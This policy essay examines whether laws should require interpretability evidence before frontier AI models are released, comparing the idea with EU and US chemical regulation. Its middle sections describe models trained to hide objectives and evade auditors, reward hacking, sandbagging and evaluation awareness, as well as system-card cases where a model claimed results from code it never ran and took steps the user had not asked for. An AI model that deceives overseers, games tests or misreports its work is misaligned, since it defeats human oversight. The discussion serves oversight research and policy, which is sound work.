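A company that already has a large interpretability team would find the condition easier to meet than its rivals. Anthropic has worked on interpretability since its founding, and it joined a $50 million investment in Goodfire, which builds tools for inspecting models. In 2025 Amodei openly said that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations. When the company proposed mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted renewed accusations that it wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. A law requiring mechanistic evidence would give critics better grounds for that accusation.

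Supporters would answer that the law can exempt small companies. Anthropic's testing proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Companies of that size can afford an interpretability team or buy tools from a firm like Goodfire. Amodei has noted that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources.

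The objection would be more serious if the certifier accepted only a method that one company had invented and kept partly secret, so a fair rule would have to rely on published methods. Anthropic has not asked for such a law, though some suspect it wants one for its own benefit.

### Amodei's move from disclosure to testing

In April 2025, Amodei wanted the law to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which of them behaved more responsibly. He also supported export controls on chips to China. If these gave democracies a lead of a year or two, he argued, they could use part of that time to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems. Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53 and, in its endorsement, asked for developers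 to provide more detail about their tests and safeguards.

By June 2026 Amodei was calling for a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. He said disclosure had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had shown that it was no longer enough. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test the most capable models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

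Neither the June essay nor the accompanying proposal for legislators, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), mentions interpretability, which was the subject of a whole essay fourteen months earlier. The choice of risks may partly explain this. Three of the four mainly concern what a model can do, which behavioural tests measure fairly well. The fourth, loss of control, also depends on what the model tends to do when it believes nobody is testing it.

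Under the framework, an independent evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. Anthropic does not specify whether that access includes weights or activations. An evaluator could try to insist on them, since the government agency could act if the evaluator lacked adequate time or access. The agency could also act if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. Its remedies would include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem.

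This shifts only part of the burden of proof to the developer. The developer must produce reports and submit to an evaluation, but someone must then find a significant risk before the agency can object to the model itself. One safeguard Anthropic suggests would also prevent the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk. If an evaluator with good access concluded that it could not tell whether a model was deceptive, none of the grounds for objecting would clearly apply and the developer could release the model, whereas a mechanistic precondition would block the release.

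A draft bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices, and that Politico obtained in October, set a higher bar. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evidence from inside a model seems unlikely to meet that test, because a hidden tendency to deceive might be very dangerous without posing an imminent threat.

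*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

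Amodei's two essays on slowing AI development may do more for mechanistic evidence, though indirectly. In September he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Anthropic committed to doing this. An evaluator with an interpretability researcher's access could read and alter activations, an ability that neither the June framework nor the British plan guarantees.

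Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". Interpretability is not one of his five principles for legislation, which are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He seems to think interpretability is as important as ever, while leaving evaluators to decide what evidence they need.

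### What each alternative would accept as proof

The alternatives to a mechanistic precondition differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Alternative | What counts as proof | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An honest account of whatever the developer did | The release goes ahead |
| Outside testing, as in Anthropic's framework | The results of an independent evaluation | The release usually goes ahead |
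| Safety case | Any evidence that supports a convincing argument for safety | The release waits |
| Public funding of research | None | The release goes ahead |
| Delayed mandate | Results from a mechanistic method that has passed validation | The release waits, once the mandate is in force |

Disclosure is the easiest of these to enact. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and foreign laws, found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice had passed, while the most demanding ones had failed. The weakness of disclosure is that the developer decides what to include. Amodei admitted this in September, writing of Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The Federation of American Scientists doubts that disclosure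 would reveal enough to rank companies by how much interpretability work they do.

Outside testing takes the choice of evidence away from the developer and works best for dangerous capabilities. If a serious attempt to get a model to help an expert make a pathogen fails, that is fairly good evidence that the model can't help a beginner. But a model may be hiding what it can do. Konrad and colleagues cite research showing that developers can prompt or train language models to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. They also cite a 2025 study in which models had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

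Companies may also look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer might argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, and support this with capability tests. For a more capable model, it might argue that monitoring would catch any attempt, and show how the monitors performed against a model that testers had told to evade them. If both arguments failed, the developer would have to show that the model would not try to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require evidence from inside the model. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer without fixing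 a method in law, and mechanistic evidence is needed only when the argument depends on it.

The difficulty is that someone has to judge the argument. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks disputes over whether to block a model are practically unavoidable given the state of risk-assessment science, though he still wants the government to have the power to block one. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, oppose using safety cases to control the pace of AI development at present. They would rather cap the amount of computing power companies use for AI research, an amount much easier to measure than safety.

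Liability after the fact could operate alongside any of these. Amodei argues, in a passage from his November essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that obeying safety regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits, but that lawsuits alone will not make AI safe. Liability could also discourage developers from doing interpretability analysis. A developer that found a worrying feature and released the model anyway would look worse in court than one that had never looked, so some lawyers might advise against looking. A legal duty to carry out the analysis would remove that option.

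Public funding would help the science without holding up any release. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US government to make interpretability a strategic research priority and support it with grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Government agencies would work with companies and interpretability researchers to find and fix weaknesses in AI systems for national security. When buying AI for high-stakes uses, they would also count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. This would require a way to rank systems by how well people understand them. The Federation suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could start developing standard measures, but calls this "potentially premature".

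That uncertainty is a reason to consider a delayed mandate, which would take effect only once a method had passed validation. Amodei's "at least at this stage" is compatible with such a mandate. Legislators could set the standard in advance, for instance by requiring independent teams to find a stated share of the mechanisms that other researchers had planted in a series of models. Anthropic has tried a small version of this exercise, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and others tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

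A convincing validation would have to be much larger. By the rule of three, a method that found the planted mechanism in all of 30 models could still miss about 10% of such mechanisms, and lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 models with no misses. Someone would have to pay for this, and the developers with the most relevant expertise would have little reason to help validate a method the law would then require them to use. A legislature could fund the validation itself and require broader safety cases until a method passed, so that developers would gain less by delaying.

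## What interpretability can show about a frontier model today

A developer could comply today with a law that only required an interpretability analysis, because Anthropic publishes such analyses of its own models. A law that required a particular finding would be harder to comply with, and how much harder depends on the finding. The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and others try to find it.

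### Looking for a planted flaw

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and trained the model to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting faults in the scoring. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

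Amodei wrote soon afterwards that some of the teams had used interpretability tools productively. A regulator can't tell from this whether those teams would have failed without the tools, and a game with one model and four teams couldn't really settle the question. The same work also introduced a behavioural method that later auditors adopted, in which the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when replying as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

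Auditing games between human teams are hard to repeat, because people can't search for the same flaw again once they know the answer. AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) replaces the human teams with an AI agent. It covers 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and presenting code that merely passes the tests as a complete solution. It uses two methods to teach a model each behaviour and two to teach it not to confess, which gives 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

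The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and made ten guesses about what that model was hiding. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, a generous standard. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every model with every set of tools, so each success rate below comes from 896 investigations.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Kind of evidence | Success rate |
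|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at the user's next message, with a helper model | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, with a helper model | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters activations to make answers more honest | Internal | 22.3% |

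The agent did best with behavioural tools. On the easiest group of models, five activation-based tools raised its average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the raw-text method reached 86.6%. This comparison somewhat overstates the raw-text method's advantage, because these models had learned their behaviour from documents and so were especially likely to reveal it when continuing one. But on the other models, the activation-based tools made almost no difference or lowered success by three or four percentage points.

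Honesty steering did harm because the altered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating these confessions. Regulators should be wary of this because an intervention can change what a model does without revealing anything true about it.

Internal tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user mentioned specific legislation. Using ordinary chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, the agent found features for AI governance and criticism of government, then asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in plain language, and in 15 with each of two behavioural methods. None of the internal tools helped with another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's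 researchers and treated everyone else normally.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but missed what it meant. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, a developer could give a regulator a complete and honest list of features, and both could miss the dangerous one.

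These results may understate what interpretability can do, since a stronger agent would probably make better use of the same tools. They may also overstate it, because the main results all come from narrowly altered versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Every model in the collection had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model.

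Developers can also train models that defeat detectors, including those that read activations, as Taylor, Black and colleagues found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Their study included harmless models, but they consider ten models and one team of investigators too few to estimate a detection rate.

In the successful AuditBench cases, the internal evidence mostly served as a lead. The agent saw a suspicious feature, asked the model about the subject and watched it misbehave. This gave the agent behavioural evidence, which a regulator can understand without knowing any interpretability. The behavioural methods still required unusual access. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually can't choose the first words of its answer or remove the chat format, so a law that gave inspectors those two abilities might accomplish a good deal by itself.

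### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

Researchers had hoped for more from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to rewrite a model's activations in a more readable form. It approximates a list of activations, *x*, as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern that ideally corresponds to one concept, and each *f* measures how active that concept is. Training penalises using many patterns at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given input and a person has relatively few to read.

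A probe is much simpler. It learns a single set of weights, *w*, from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and flags an answer when *w* · *x* exceeds a threshold, where *x* is the model's internal activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods did about as well as classifiers using autoencoder features in four difficult situations: few examples, one category much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. If autoencoders recovered the concepts a model uses, classifiers using their features should beat those using raw activations, particularly when the data are poor. The autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and flaws in datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without them.

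Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers came to a similar view in 2025, finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than techniques that were much simpler and used fewer resources. They then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same disappointment with attempts to use feature maps for tasks like lie detection, followed by renewed excitement about newer methods.

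The results are more mixed for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites a benchmark on which prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability methods. More recently, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reported that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

The comparison with probes matters most when a regulator can name the danger. To check whether a model represents a request as being about pathogens, somebody can label examples and train a probe, and there is little reason to demand anything more elaborate. But a probe can't find a problem that nobody thought to label. Autoencoders might, because they need no labels, though tests on known concepts are weak evidence of how well they would do it.

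Autoencoder output is awkward as legal evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists among the known failures features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Two auditors could therefore scan the same model with the same method and give the regulator different lists of features.

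### Internal analysis in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has made internal analysis a regular part of its system cards. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, the features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers then used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the output, and identified the most influential ones.

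By September Anthropic was using a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at one point in a text into a written description. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. An AI investigator used the autoencoder to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. The findings were then grouped into patterns and reviewed by people.

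In one session the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it could not run code. A careful reader could have caught the false claim from the transcript alone, but could not have told whether the model was confused or making it up. According to the description of its activations, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing the experiment. This is useful to know because a confused model may need a different remedy from a dishonest one.

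Other findings concern how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. In some transcripts the model wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action when its activations suggested it had already decided to. In others it took an important step the user hadn't asked for, while internally representing the user as having approved it. Anthropic said it had seen the same kinds of problem in earlier models and did not regard any of them as a sign of significant misalignment.

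The analysis had two limits that a legal requirement would need to address. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, and further training could have changed the mechanisms before release. The investigator also looked only at transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. The analysis could therefore explain known suspicious behaviour in more depth, but it was unlikely to find flaws that had never shown up in behaviour, which are the main reason for wanting mechanistic evidence.

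Nothing public suggests that any of these analyses changed a release decision. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on its system card, attributes this to the model's ability to find unknown flaws in almost all important software, which people discovered by observing its behaviour. The alignment risk rating rose with Mythos 5.1 in response to incidents, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

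*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* reports a common view that interpretability research rarely affects deployment decisions. It counts the use of activations in Anthropic's 2025 safety audit of Claude among the few concrete and validated applications. Interpretability may have had more influence in private, for instance by leading researchers to correct a problem during training.

### Present, causal or absent

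A regulator might want mechanistic evidence that a mechanism is present, that it causes some behaviour, or that the model contains no dangerous mechanism. Developers can often show that a mechanism is present, and sometimes that it causes the behaviour.

Showing that a model has a particular internal feature requires only one convincing example. For instance, researchers can find a pattern of activations that accompanies deception, then check that it appears in new cases of deception and not in other cases. Even this is easy to get wrong. Lan and colleagues warn about "interpretability illusions", explanations that fit the examples that inspired them but fail on a wider set. They also cite work showing that some methods produce plausible explanations of meaningless patterns. The written descriptions in Anthropic's system card carry this risk too, since fluent prose can make a wrong interpretation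 sound authoritative. A developer can deal with most of this risk through ordinary scientific care.

Researchers have to intervene on the mechanism to show that it causes the behaviour. They can remove it to test whether the behaviour stops (necessity), or switch it on to test whether the behaviour starts (sufficiency). The experiment that swapped Texas for California was an intervention of this kind, but it covered only one short answer. Many studies of language models likewise examine one predicted token (a word or part of a word), according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. An agent that spends hours on a coding task produces many thousands of tokens.

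Causal claims can also be weaker than they look. For Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded from internal readouts that evaluation awareness had shaped some concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Measuring that effect would require an experiment that suppresses the awareness, because a judge that reads descriptions of activations can only suggest a cause.

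Lan and colleagues mention the deeper difficulty that several different circuits may account for the same behaviour equally well. This should trouble a regulator less than it troubles a scientist who wants the true explanation. If switching off a set of components reliably stops a model from sabotaging its work, the regulator has learned something useful even if another description of those components would fit the data too.

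Absence is far harder to establish, because one overlooked mechanism is enough to make the claim false. The difficulty starts with how much of the model the tools can see. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, so the full equation is

*x* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ + *e*,

where *e* is whatever the approximation leaves out. If part of a dangerous mechanism is in *e*, nobody reading the features will see it. Even within the part that the features cover, a quiet feature doesn't prove that a concept is absent. Lan and colleagues describe "absorption", in which a feature that seems to represent a concept fails to respond in some of the cases where it should. The concept may still be there, recorded under a more specific feature.

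The results of an internal scan also depend on which prompts researchers try. A mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger may stay inactive on all of them, so a scan can miss it, just as a behavioural test can. A scan does better than a behavioural test when a model behaves well because it suspects a test, since the suspicion should be active during the test. It loses that advantage if the model would misbehave only on encountering something specific, such as a particular company's code.

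Some methods build a simpler replacement that behaves similarly to the original network and study that instead. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to examine how fragile such replacements are. The same mathematics can certify when an interpretation is trustworthy, which is the kind of guarantee a regulator would want. But certifying that one explanation is faithful does not rule out dangerous behavior that remains unexplained.

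*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability. That is a reason to want mechanistic evidence that a model lacks harmful properties, but it doesn't show that developers can produce such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. It contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, where products often have to meet numerical reliability standards.

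Anthropic relies on several kinds of evidence when it argues that a flaw is absent. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. It says each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

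Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that recognised tests might mislead both this year's assessment and the previous ones, which would undermine several of the arguments at once. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Its argument is a safety case that uses interpretability as one of several sources of evidence, and it would probably not satisfy a law that demanded mechanistic proof of absence.

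A regulator who wanted a more modest finding would still need standards for judging it, and researchers are only starting to write them. Lan and colleagues want guidelines like those in biology that set the minimum a researcher must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. They offer examples rather than a finished set, and say nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They also worry that passing a checklist could make a study seem more rigorous than it is. Barez and colleagues propose a framework for assessing interpretability claims along five dimensions, but they too list false confidence among the risks of the research. They describe mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many.

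### What a clean scan would be worth

Suppose that a regulator accepts something short of proof and requires a scan for hidden flaws. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Before the scan there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. If it does, the scan raises an alarm 70% of the time (its sensitivity), and if it doesn't, the scan comes back clean 95% of the time (its specificity). For 10,000 such models, the results would be:

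| | Alarm | Clean scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| No hidden flaw | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 825 | 9,175 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,175 models with a clean scan, 150 have a flaw, so the chance that a cleared model is flawed is

150 / 9,175 ≈ 1.6%.

The scan has cut the risk by about two-thirds, which is useful but might not be enough if the flaw could lead to a catastrophe. Across twenty independent releases, all with clean scans, the chance that at least one model was flawed would be about 28%, compared with 64% without scans.

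Only 350 of the 825 flagged models (42%) have a flaw, so a law that blocked every flagged model would block more sound models than flawed ones. Treating a flag as grounds for a longer investigation would make more sense. Developers would object to the delay, with some justification, but delaying a sound model by a few months may be reasonable if the same rule stops a dangerous one.

This calculation assumes 70% sensitivity, but nobody has measured how sensitive any interpretability method is to flaws that arise naturally. If sensitivity were 20%, a clean scan would reduce the risk only from 5% to about 4.2%.

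Success at finding planted flaws is a poor substitute for evidence about flaws that develop on their own during training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained each behaviour into their models deliberately and narrowly. Other research has found that such training alters a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations. A flaw that develops gradually throughout training could be more diffuse and harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that results varied with the training method, from an average success rate of 51% on the easiest group of models to 22% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group future frontier models will resemble.

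Measuring how often interpretability finds natural flaws would require a collection of models whose flaws had been discovered in some other way. Toxicologists can check a test based on a chemical's mechanism against substances they already know to be poisonous, but interpretability researchers have few equivalents. Developers could start a collection by keeping old versions of models that later misbehaved, mixing them with versions that had caused no trouble, and giving them all to auditors who had not heard about the incidents. The resulting figure would probably still be too high, because it would leave out flaws that nobody ever noticed, but it would be better than one based only on planted flaws.

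### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Even if the deadline is the end of that year, about thirteen months remain, and published results are some way short of the goal. In AuditBench, an agent using tools that read activations succeeded just under half the time on average on the models where those tools helped most, and it had ten guesses per attempt. The tools did not help on harder models.

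Better results seem likely soon. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic now uses, and their agent was much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They expect more capable agents to depend less on how researchers package the tools. In little more than a year, Anthropic has gone from an exercise with one planted flaw to examining the internals of its major models around the time of release, and it has found states not mentioned in the models' output. By the end of 2027, a good AI auditor with these tools could plausibly find most planted flaws in a collection like AuditBench.

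That would be a real achievement, but it would not meet the goal in the sense a law needs. "Most model problems" includes problems that nobody has discovered, so there is no total to measure success against. "Reliably" implies a known miss rate, and nobody has one for natural flaws. Amodei's longer estimate of five to ten years seems more realistic. Legislators who want a delayed mandate would do better to tie it to a detection rate measured by independent teams than to any company's target date.

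## How chemical laws place the burden of proof

Before REACH, European law required producers to test "new" chemicals, those first sold after September 1981, before selling more than 10 kilograms a year. Producers could go on selling older, "existing" chemicals untested. There were 100,106 existing chemicals, and they made up more than 99% of all chemicals on the market by volume, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the white paper that proposed REACH.

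### Why the EU reversed the burden

National authorities were responsible for assessing the risks of existing substances. They chose about 140 as priorities and finished assessing only a few. An authority could demand tests from a company only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, and as the European Commission pointed out, this was almost impossible without test results. A company had little reason to study a substance it was already selling, because it gained nothing from finding the substance safe and any hazard it found would give the authorities the proof they lacked.

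In 1999 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that the basic data for a first screening of risks were publicly available for less than 20% of the chemicals it studied, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2018). The *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) gives 20% as the figure for all 100,106 existing substances, but the study covered only those with a production volume above 1,000 tonnes a year. The share was probably lower for the rest, since a minor product earns less money to spend on testing. Some companies may have had unpublished data that authorities couldn't see or use.

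Once companies had to test new substances, about 70% turned out to be dangerous in some respect, which suggested that many of the old ones might be too. The white paper also argued that the rules for new substances held back innovation. A company that developed a safer solvent had to pay for tests that were not required for its competitor's older solvent.

The Commission also didn't expect lawsuits to fill the gap. An injured person usually has to prove that a particular substance caused the harm, which is very hard if the illness appears decades later and nobody has tested the substance.

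The Commission concluded that companies should produce the data and assess the risks, and that authorities should check their work. REACH, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), therefore makes manufacturers, importers and users responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm health or the environment.

### One solvent's path through REACH

Suppose a Belgian company wants to make 1,200 tonnes a year of a new solvent, and a Polish company wants to import 50 tonnes of it. Under European Union law, each company must register the solvent with ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, before making or importing it. This rule, headed "No data, no market", applies from one tonne per company per year. It exempts polymers and lets companies use a substance for research and development for five years before registering it.

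What goes into the dossier depends on the tonnage:

| Tonnes a year per company | Examples of what the law adds at this level | When the company owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical properties, skin irritation, damage to DNA in bacteria | At registration |
| 10 or more | Effects of repeated doses over 28 days, a report on safe use | At registration |
| 100 or more | Effects over 90 days, harm to unborn offspring | A test proposal at registration, results later |
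| 1,000 or more | Effects on fertility and the next generation | A test proposal at registration, results later |

The Belgian company must provide data at all four levels, but at the two highest it can register with a proposal for any test it has not yet done. ECHA examines each proposal first, partly to prevent unnecessary experiments on animals, which is humane and saves money. However, sales may begin before the long-term studies are done, even though the law requires them because so much of the solvent will be in use. At any level, a company may also replace or omit a standard test if it can justify doing so under the rules on adaptations.

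The two companies have to share data and costs so that nobody repeats a test. As lead registrant, the Belgian company submits the hazard data for both, and each company separately reports its identity and uses. The Polish company needs only the data required for 50 tonnes. It may file separately if a joint filing would be disproportionately expensive or reveal trade secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data, but it has to explain why.

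ECHA then has three weeks to check that the dossier contains everything the law requires. This completeness check "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data or justifications, so a careless study can pass. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline and rejects the registration if the company doesn't meet it. If the dossier is complete, ECHA gives it a registration number. Production can begin after three weeks unless ECHA has objected.

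The solvent is now legally on sale, although nobody at ECHA has judged whether the evidence shows it is safe. By December 2017, companies had submitted 65,000 dossiers for about 17,000 substances in this way. The European Commission noted that companies had met the deadlines for older substances without major disruption to the market.

A second check, the compliance check, examines the content of a dossier, including the studies, any adaptations and the safety report. ECHA may never carry one out on the solvent's dossier. Under the original version of the European Union's *Article 41 Compliance check of registrations* (2007), ECHA had to check at least 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised this to 20% because a significant number of dossiers were probably deficient. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to meet the new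 minimum for registrations of 100 tonnes or more, and has until the end of 2027 for smaller ones.

Suppose ECHA picks the solvent's dossier in the solvent's third year on the market and decides that a study of harm to unborn offspring is inadequate. ECHA has 12 months to draft a request for a new study. It adopts the request only after the company has had a chance to comment and the authorities of the member states have agreed unanimously. If they can't agree, the Commission decides. The company then gets time to do the study and can keep selling the solvent while it does.

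This can take years. In March 2013 a company submitted a dossier for furilazole, a chemical that protects maize from weedkillers, at between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Five years and one month later, ECHA's *Decision on a Compliance Check* (2018) asked for missing information that included something as basic as the composition of the substance, as well as a study of harm before birth.

Member states can also investigate a substance that worries them and ask for data beyond the standard requirements. If the new evidence shows that the solvent damages fertility, two further procedures are available.

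One is authorisation, which starts when a member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, proposes the solvent as a "substance of very high concern". If the Commission later adds it to the authorisation list, companies have to stop using it by a set date unless they have permission for a particular use. To get permission, a company generally has to show either that it can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. A company that applies early enough can keep using the solvent while the Commission decides.

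The other is restriction, in which the EU bans a substance or limits its use. Here the authorities have to show that the risk is unacceptable, much as they did before REACH. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/859* (2026) restricted one substance, 2,4-dinitrotoluene, in manufactured articles. In 2023, five countries proposed a much larger restriction covering PFAS, the thousands of long-lasting substances known as "forever chemicals". As of April 2026, the proposal still needed a final opinion from ECHA's economic committee, a draft from the Commission and a vote by the member states, according to *Chemicals* (2026), a bulletin from the testing company Eurofins.

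REACH shifts the burden of producing data from the authorities to companies for nearly every substance, but it requires a company to justify continued use only after the authorities have singled a substance out. In 2018 the European Commission acknowledged that there had been fewer new restrictions than it originally expected.

### The United States before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979. To order tests on one of them, EPA had to issue a regulation showing that existing data were insufficient and testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that production and exposure were substantial. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony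 on behalf of Congress's audit office, reported that issuing such a regulation took two to ten years. By then, EPA had required tests for only about 200 chemicals.

Banning a chemical was harder. EPA spent ten years preparing to ban asbestos, a known cause of lung cancer, and reviewed more than 100 studies of its risks. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the resulting rule. The act required EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, and the court held that EPA had not shown why milder measures would fail. In almost 33 years EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

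A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it started producing a new chemical. It had to submit any test results it already had but did not have to obtain new ones, and Stephenson reported that 85% of notices contained no health or safety data. EPA mostly estimated the dangers by comparing the new molecule with similar ones. The agency could ask for more data but rarely did, and if it took no action, the company could start production after 90 days.

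Congress rewrote the law in 2016. A company now has to wait for EPA to determine the risk of each new chemical, which turns the old notice into something close to an application for approval. EPA must also evaluate the risks of existing chemicals, can order tests more easily, and no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome option.

The number of new chemicals has since fallen sharply. Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, gave the Senate these figures:

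| | Before the reform | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of new chemicals | 600 or more a year | 437 | 156 |
| Notices that production or import had begun | 364 (in 2015) | 301 | 42 |

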